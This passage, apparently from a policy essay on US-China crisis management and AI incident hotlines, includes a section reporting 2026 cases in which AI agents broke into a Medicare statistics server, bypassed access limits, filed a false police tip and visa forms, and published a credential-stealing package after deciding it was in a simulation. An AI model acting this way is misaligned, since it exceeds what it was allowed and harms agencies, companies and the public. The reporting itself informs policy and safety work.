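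Three accidents are a small sample, though. By the same yardstick as for a single wargame, three accidents without a war are compatible with a risk of war per accident anywhere from zero to about 71 percent. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, none of which ended in a collision. This suggests that a collision is unlikely in any one intercept, but it doesn't show what would happen after a collision.

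The other reading is that these crises were milder than one over Taiwan would be. Belgrade is thousands of kilometres from China, and no Chinese forces were there to respond. The Hainan collision involved a few aircraft on an ordinary day. The balloon had nobody aboard. No commander in any of the three had reason to fear that waiting until the next morning would lose a war.

The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials from Swaine's project, gives reasons to expect a worse crisis over Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as a matter of sovereignty and the Communist Party's legitimacy, while many in Washington see it as a test of whether allies can rely on the United States. Chinese officials tend to assume that Washington encourages whatever Taipei does, and to believe that China cares more about the outcome than the United States does.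 Each government might then escalate to test the other's resolve, and make threats that it can't withdraw without losing face.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 is a partial test of the games. China fired missiles into waters near the island, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and nobody fought. But no accident happened during the crisis. Swaine also argues that the crisis helped set off the Chinese military build-up of the following decades, so the same standoff today would involve a much stronger China.

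The situation in the Hoover game, a deadly accident during a Taiwan standoff, has therefore never occurred. The record is good evidence against the claim that any accident between the two countries will spiral. It is much weaker evidence about an accident between fleets that already expect to fight, and there the second reading seems more convincing. Jiang could safely ignore the telephone for a week because nothing irreversible was likely to happen in the meantime.

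### Seat belts for speeding drivers

American officials mostly treat contact between the two militaries as a safety measure. On this view, a hotline is most useful when relations are worst, so closing it after an accident makes no sense.

Beijing has tended to treat military contact as a result of good relations, and to suspend it when Washington does something Beijing considers hostile. Chinese officials also worry that safety arrangements encourage risky behaviour, which American officials have described as a fear of handing seat belts to speeding drivers. On this reasoning, a hotline that makes it safer for American planes to fly along China's coast may lead to more flights.

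Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, defended this position at a conference in Singapore in June 2023. He asked why all these incidents happened near China and not near other countries, and said the best way to prevent them was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away. He had refused to meet Austin there, and Beijing said Washington should first lift the sanctions it had imposed on Li in 2018. That demand was about respect and had little to do with collisions.

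The Chinese accounts of the three crises show the same difference. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese leaders tend to explain crises by assigning blame and drawing on history, while Americans treat each crisis as a separate problem to solve. In 1999 Washington explained how a targeting error had happened, but Beijing wanted an apology, an investigation and punishment for those responsible. In 2001 Americans asked when they could have their crew back, and Chinese officials asked who was at fault. The letter worked because its wording let each government tell its own public who was at fault.

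The manual lists causes of delay other than punishment, including separate civilian and military chains of command, the need for agreement among the most senior leaders, and subordinates who are afraid to pass on bad news. It says that differences between the foreign ministry and the military affected how Beijing handled both Belgrade and Hainan. After the Hainan collision, Jiang presumably depended on the Chinese military for an account of what its own pilot had done. The manual advises against assuming that a failure to answer is hostile.

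That advice is sensible but hard to follow in the Taiwan Strait. A twelve-hour silence from Beijing might mean that it is punishing Washington, that Chinese leaders can't agree, or that China is preparing an attack, and all three would look the same to the crew of an American carrier.

Washington also withholds contact, so the two capitals differ less than Americans sometimes suggest. After the Hainan collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut back military exchanges with China, and in 2023 Blinken postponed the visit. But Washington usually limits this to visits and exchanges, and wants the emergency line left open.

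Chinese officers do sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the US presidential election, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that none was coming. This contact may have been easier than the others because nobody had died and neither side owed an apology.

Unlike most of the games here, the simulations and talks behind the Quincy manual included Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. They took place over more than 15 years, with some funding from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Both sides often recognised the danger of uncontrolled escalation and looked for ways out, but they also often misread each other's signals. Retired officers are not Xi's advisers, and they may have wanted to leave Americans with a particular impression, but these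 exchanges are still better evidence about Chinese thinking than games in which Americans play the Chinese side.

### An AI agent looks up medical spending

In 2026, AI systems began to cause incidents on government computers without orders from any government. The best-documented incident was in Australia, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

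In June, during a test inside OpenAI, an agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on the 19th, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back.

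OpenAI confirmed the intrusion and apologised for it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the model had asked a question, received no answer, and "scaled the fence" when it should have left (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026).

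Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and many of the messages were hoaxes, according to the minister responsible. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

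Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and OpenAI admitted it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

By then there was a second case, in which an OpenAI model had queried a New South Wales fire-history service in a way its operators had not intended and obtained statistics the service did not publish. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) says state officials believe this also happened in June. OpenAI told them on 1 October.

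### A false murder tip

On 9 October the AI company Anthropic published its own list of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

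On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page about the murder. In the tip form, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Its instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

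The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Claude models also filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department had processed none of them when the filings came to light.

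| Incident | Date | Government told | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 10 September | 83 days |
| New South Wales fire records | June | 1 October | At least 93 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |

### A confession before anyone noticed the crime

The slow detection fits the scripts of the attribution exercises, in which a government doesn't know what has hit it, though these governments didn't even know they had been hit. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into three private organisations' systems during hacking tests. By the time of the report, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three, and both had also failed to detect the intrusion.

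Intent was also unclear, sometimes even to the model. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a booby-trapped software package. It reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet it could see was real, but then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the package, which stole a security company's credentials. An outside investigator would have seen an ordinary theft, because the evidence that it was a mistake was in Anthropic's transcripts.

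RAND's Robot Insurgency game starts with the damage and identifies the culprit later, but in Australia the company responsible admitted the breach before the victim knew about it, so officials never had to choose a suspect. The breach involved a server in Canberra, with no deaths, no rival government and no military forces on alert. Albanese could take the matter to a chief executive, whereas Beijing would probably hold Washington responsible for an American company's agent.

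The incident could easily have involved China, since an agent that looks up health statistics has no obvious reason to avoid Chinese websites. Suppose Chinese investigators had found the same intrusion on a health ministry server in June. They would have traced the commands to an American company that also works for the Pentagon, and found a test file like one an intruder might leave to check whether an attack has worked. The true explanation, that the agent was working on a researcher's question about medical spending, would have been hard to believe, and the company's weeks of silence after finding out would have looked like concealment.

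Admitting it sooner might not have been enough. Beijing rejected Clinton's explanation of the Belgrade bombing even though it came within a day, while Canberra accepted OpenAI's after 83 days, despite being furious about the delay. The two cases differ in almost every way, most obviously because the bombing killed people, but they suggest that whether an explanation is believed depends at least as much on who hears it as on how quickly it comes. OpenAI also offered Services Australia supporting evidence, but it might hesitate to give Beijing the records of how its unreleased models work.

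These are also only the incidents that companies looked for and chose to publish. Both reviews came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Developers that have not searched their records may have had similar incidents.

A channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents would not shorten the time a company takes to report one. In the Australian case, the prime minister's office heard of the breach after 92 days, and OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83, so even a perfect hotline between governments could have saved at most nine days.

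## Hotlines, incident notices and human-control pledges between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their leaders had made one earlier promise about AI, in November 2024, to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Neither commitment clearly covers an AI weapon that misfires near Taiwan. Most of the details a working channel would need exist only in proposals from outside experts.

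### Two accounts of one summit

Biden and Xi started a formal AI dialogue in California in November 2023. A year later they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Progress then stalled. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler.

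The subject came up again in the trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

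The first Chinese account of the meeting between Trump and Xi was vague. It said the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents".

On 26 September China's State Council published almost the same two commitments as Washington, with "AI" in place of "SI". This indicates that Beijing had also accepted the hotline, which these two texts alone do not show. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

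"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference in wording is probably harmless, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a channel that covered only those would leave out a ship's missile defences.

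The sentence about keeping AI under human control comes from the Chinese account, and the passages that match across the accounts contain only promises of talks and a channel. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons therefore seems to be the only joint promise about human control by the two countries' leaders. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

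### Which phone would ring?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, and that their talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later the November talks were still due, and public statements had not explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

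By early December there was no public sign that the exchange had taken place or that the channel was working, though officials may have met without announcing it.

Bessent described warnings about incidents involving each country's models, which would suit a case where an AI agent breaks into a foreign ministry's computers. If a destroyer's automated defences killed a Chinese crew, one military would more naturally notify the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but that the Chinese statement gave few details. Either channel could handle an AI cyberattack on a military network, and officials would lose time if they had to choose between them during the attack.

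The AI channel grew out of trade talks that reached their eighth round in September, so the officials involved know each other and have other reasons to take a call. But in September Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. If it collapses, Beijing might suspend the AI talks along with everything else, as it has done with military contacts.

### What the nuclear pledge leaves out

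The 2024 statement rules out a system that launches nuclear weapons without a human decision. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a similar agreement in their 2021 paper for CNAS. They thought it might be easy to reach because most states would sign only if they already kept people in charge, and so would lose little if another signatory cheated.

They also saw a drawback to giving up automatic retaliation. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want such a system because it could then wait when a warning came in. Without one, it might feel more pressure to launch on a false alarm. Few people would accept an automatic launch system for that reason, but a nuclear planner could make the argument.

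The 2024 pledge covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It allows AI to watch for missiles and to advise the president that an attack has begun. A decision made by a person with ten minutes and an AI as the only source of information would still satisfy it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of bringing AI further into nuclear and related systems.

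Stokes and Remler wanted Trump to reaffirm the pledge at his meeting with Xi in May 2026 and then hand it to working-level experts to decide what it means in practice. They also wanted talks on conventional weapons, where accidents are more likely. Their examples are an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target and an autonomous ship colliding with another country's. Their case is diplomatic and draws on the recent use of AI in real wars. They cite no wargame, although CNAS had run one on uncrewed ships three years earlier.

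### Rules from the age of privateers

Horowitz and Scharre's most ambitious idea was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would set out how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave around a rival's forces. Governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a military hotline for incidents.

The two models were the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement and prize law, a body of rules that began in the 12th century and governed how ships treated each other in wartime. A captain at sea could not ask the government for instructions, so the rules had to settle in advance which ships the captain could attack, how ships should identify themselves, and what had to happen to a captured crew. An autonomous boat that has lost its radio link cannot ask for instructions either, and a rival has to be able to guess what it will do.

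Ideally, breaking a rule harms the country that breaks it. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Horowitz and Scharre thought a "shoot second" posture for autonomous systems might work similarly. If every navy adopted it, none would have a reason to shoot first unless it wanted a fight.

Prize law also shows how such rules fail. Governments tried to apply it to submarines early in the 20th century, but a submarine had to surface to comply, which exposed it to attack. The advantage of ignoring the rules was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A navy could likewise abandon a rule requiring drone boats to announce themselves once it found that hidden boats won battles.

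The proposal is meant as a starting point for research. It draws on history and on workshops held in 2019 and 2020, but was not tested in a wargame. There was some interest in China in such measures. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had argued for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

### What American and Chinese experts propose

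Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Its members found early on that they sometimes used the same words to mean different things, so each team wrote a glossary for the other to read (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*).

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, describes them. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own or deciding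 to use nuclear weapons, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, in case automated cyber defences start a flash war. A government could use it to tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. As Reuters reports it, the argument rests on reasoning about how such systems might interact, not on a wargame that tested it.

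Another paper from the dialogue, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and colleagues, includes practical proposals from Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon. He suggests a shared list of the ways military AI can fail, standard procedures for telling the other side about unintended effects, and agreed methods of proving that a message is genuine. Those methods would help a caller prove that they are not the AI, a problem players raised in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

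Kahl also proposes requiring human approval for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one navy shadows another. This proposal is much closer to the Hoover scenario than the nuclear pledge is. Washington might readily agree to it when tensions are low, but find it harder to comply once a fleet commander asked for full autonomy.

The dialogue's members think their governments should run simulations next. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member, calls for joint crisis simulations and suggests disputed waters as a subject, but warns that no set of scenarios will include every plausible future. Sisson adds that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI crisis is, which makes it hard to agree on which kind to prevent first.

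### Testing the software that gives advice

In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the May summit, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan want each country to test any AI that advises officials for a bias towards escalation before using it in nuclear, military or crisis decisions. The tests would also check whether the AI treats some countries differently, makes things up when uncertain, or changes its advice when given misleading instructions. Neither government would have to reveal its code.

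Although Jensen and Atalan had run the CSIS wargame on a rival's AI, they base this proposal on tests of language models. In one test, a Chinese model called Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose it about as often, though Jensen and Atalan emphasise the danger from Chinese models. They also report that DeepSeek, another Chinese model, recommended nuclear use in over 10 percent of answers about crises. In the larger nuclear benchmark that Jensen and colleagues published in August, no model did so in more than 2 percent of answers. An American negotiator who opened by claiming that Chinese AI is the dangerous kind would have weak evidence for it.

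The proposal doesn't depend on those figures. A bigger difficulty is that a model's behaviour seems to depend heavily on its instructions, as League and Dawson's game suggests. A system could pass every test as a neutral adviser and still recommend an attack when an officer asks it how to win. And if neither side shows the other its systems, each has to trust the test results the other reports.

Jensen and Atalan also want a standing incident channel, so that leaders can find out whether an apparent signal is official policy, a machine's error or the work of a third party.

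### From a misfire to a message

Put together, the proposals suggest how an incident notice could work. The times in this example are invented.

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. an American ship's automated defences fire on a Chinese patrol vessel in the Taiwan Strait. The captain knows almost at once that nobody gave the order, and stops the system. By 2:10 the fleet has reported to its headquarters, where an officer looks up the event in the list of incidents that the two countries have agreed to report. Without a list, officials would start to argue at this point about whether the incident had to be reported.

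The White House then has to approve the message. Some advisers will object that an admission could expose the United States to demands for compensation, or that it tells Beijing about a weakness in the fleet's defences. Jiang's third category helps here, because a president can report that a shooting is under investigation before anyone knows the cause. (If a language model writes the first draft, someone should check that it admits the accident, which no model in Payne's games did.)

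At 2:30 the message goes out with a code that the two sides exchanged in advance. It identifies the ship and the time of the shooting, reports that no one ordered it, and lists what the fleet has done to prevent another. A duty officer in Beijing checks the code and passes the message to the leadership and the Chinese fleet, whose commander reads it at about 2:50. Technical records and a fuller explanation follow over the next few days.

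Although fifty minutes would be quick for two governments, it would be very slow for a captain under fire. The notice can influence what Beijing does that morning, but probably not whether the damaged ship shoots back. To influence that decision, the two crews would need to talk directly by radio in the first minute or two.

When a company's AI agent causes the incident, as in Australia, the main delay comes before the two governments contact each other. An incident channel would be more useful if both countries also required their AI companies to report incidents quickly to their own governments.

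### An attacker would plead accident too

A government that had ordered the shooting would have good reason to send the same message, because it might delay retaliation long enough for that government to fire again.

An accident notice should change Beijing's mind only to the extent that an honest government is more likely than an attacker to send one. Suppose that Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that a government would send a notice after 90 percent of accidents and 60 percent of attacks. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, Beijing would receive 90 honest notices and 60 false ones. A given notice would then have a 60 percent chance of being honest (90 in 150), only slightly better than the even odds Beijing started with.

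The message is more convincing if it comes with a step an attacker would not want to take, such as shutting down the weapon that fired. If honest governments still take that step 90 percent of the time but attackers only 20 percent, 90 of every 110 such messages are honest, and Beijing's belief in an accident rises to about 82 percent.

Beijing's starting point matters as much as the message:

| Belief in an accident beforehand | After a message alone | After a message and a shutdown |
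|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

In the Los Angeles example, the threshold for retaliating was 71 percent certainty that the rival was responsible, or 50 percent if an invasion seemed likely. A Chinese leadership in the top row starts out 80 percent sure that the attack was deliberate. A message alone lowers that to 73 percent, which is still above both thresholds, so the leadership would retaliate. It would wait if the shutdown were added, because its certainty would drop to 47 percent.

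A leadership that initially sees a 50 percent chance that an incident was an accident, and receives only a message, ends up more trusting than one that starts at 20 percent and also sees a shutdown. This is the best argument for more routine proposals, such as glossaries and lists of known failures, which can't prevent a misfire but might persuade Chinese officers beforehand that misfires happen.

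Once a channel exists, failing to send a notice also becomes evidence of an attack. With the same numbers, 10 honest governments and 40 attackers send nothing, so the estimated probability of an accident drops from 50 percent to 20 percent. An honest government that delays its notice because officials disagree over the wording could therefore look guiltier than it would have with no channel.

The 82 percent figure also relies on generous assumptions. The Americans would have to do something the Chinese fleet could see, such as turning off a radar or moving the ship out of range. Even an honest president might refuse, because the American fleet would lose part of its defences during a standoff. If only half of honest governments took the step, belief would rise to 71 percent when they did and fall to 38 percent when they didn't.

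Some attackers would willingly shut the weapon down. An attacker that wanted to sink one particular ship no longer needs the weapon once the ship has sunk. If half of all attackers are in that position, the message and shutdown together are worth little more than the message alone, at 64 percent. A better step in such cases would require an attacker to give up its gains, for example by pulling its whole fleet back from the area it had just cleared.

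### Is a promise without enforcement worth having?

The sceptics have a fair amount of evidence. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification. Stokes and Remler, who favour talks, concede that Beijing has a poor record of keeping commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. A hotline also doesn't help if nobody answers, as Austin found during the balloon crisis.

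Washington and Beijing could also mean different things by a pledge of human control. Washington might mean that an officer approves each shot, and Beijing that an officer can stop a system that is already shooting. Jiang therefore wants an agreed definition. Even that may not be enough, since Sun points out that in many systems nominally under human control, the human does little more than give formal approval. Kahl adds that an outsider can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and that the openness needed to prove compliance could help the other side's spies.

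Lonergan replies that critics are using the wrong standard. The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures. They are not arms control, since they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power. Such a measure can be worth having if it makes one misunderstanding less likely, even if both governments remain free to ignore it.

The lack of enforcement is a weaker objection to incident notices than to arms-control treaties. A treaty needs inspectors because a country that gives up a weapon is in danger if its rival secretly keeps one. A country that reports its accidents gives up very little, and it isn't much worse off if its rival reports none. The objection is stronger against pledges of human control, because a navy that really requires officers to approve every shot will react more slowly than a rival that only pretends to.

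Unanswered calls are a problem even by Lonergan's lower standard, since a hotline that no one answers in a crisis doesn't help the two sides communicate. Designing the hotline for written messages may be part of the remedy. Jiang Zemin could put off Clinton's call in 1999, but a written notice reaches a duty officer whether or not Chinese leaders are willing to talk. They could then read that a shooting was an accident without appearing to reward Washington with a conversation. Regular test messages would also help, because each side would already know whether silence from the other was unusual.
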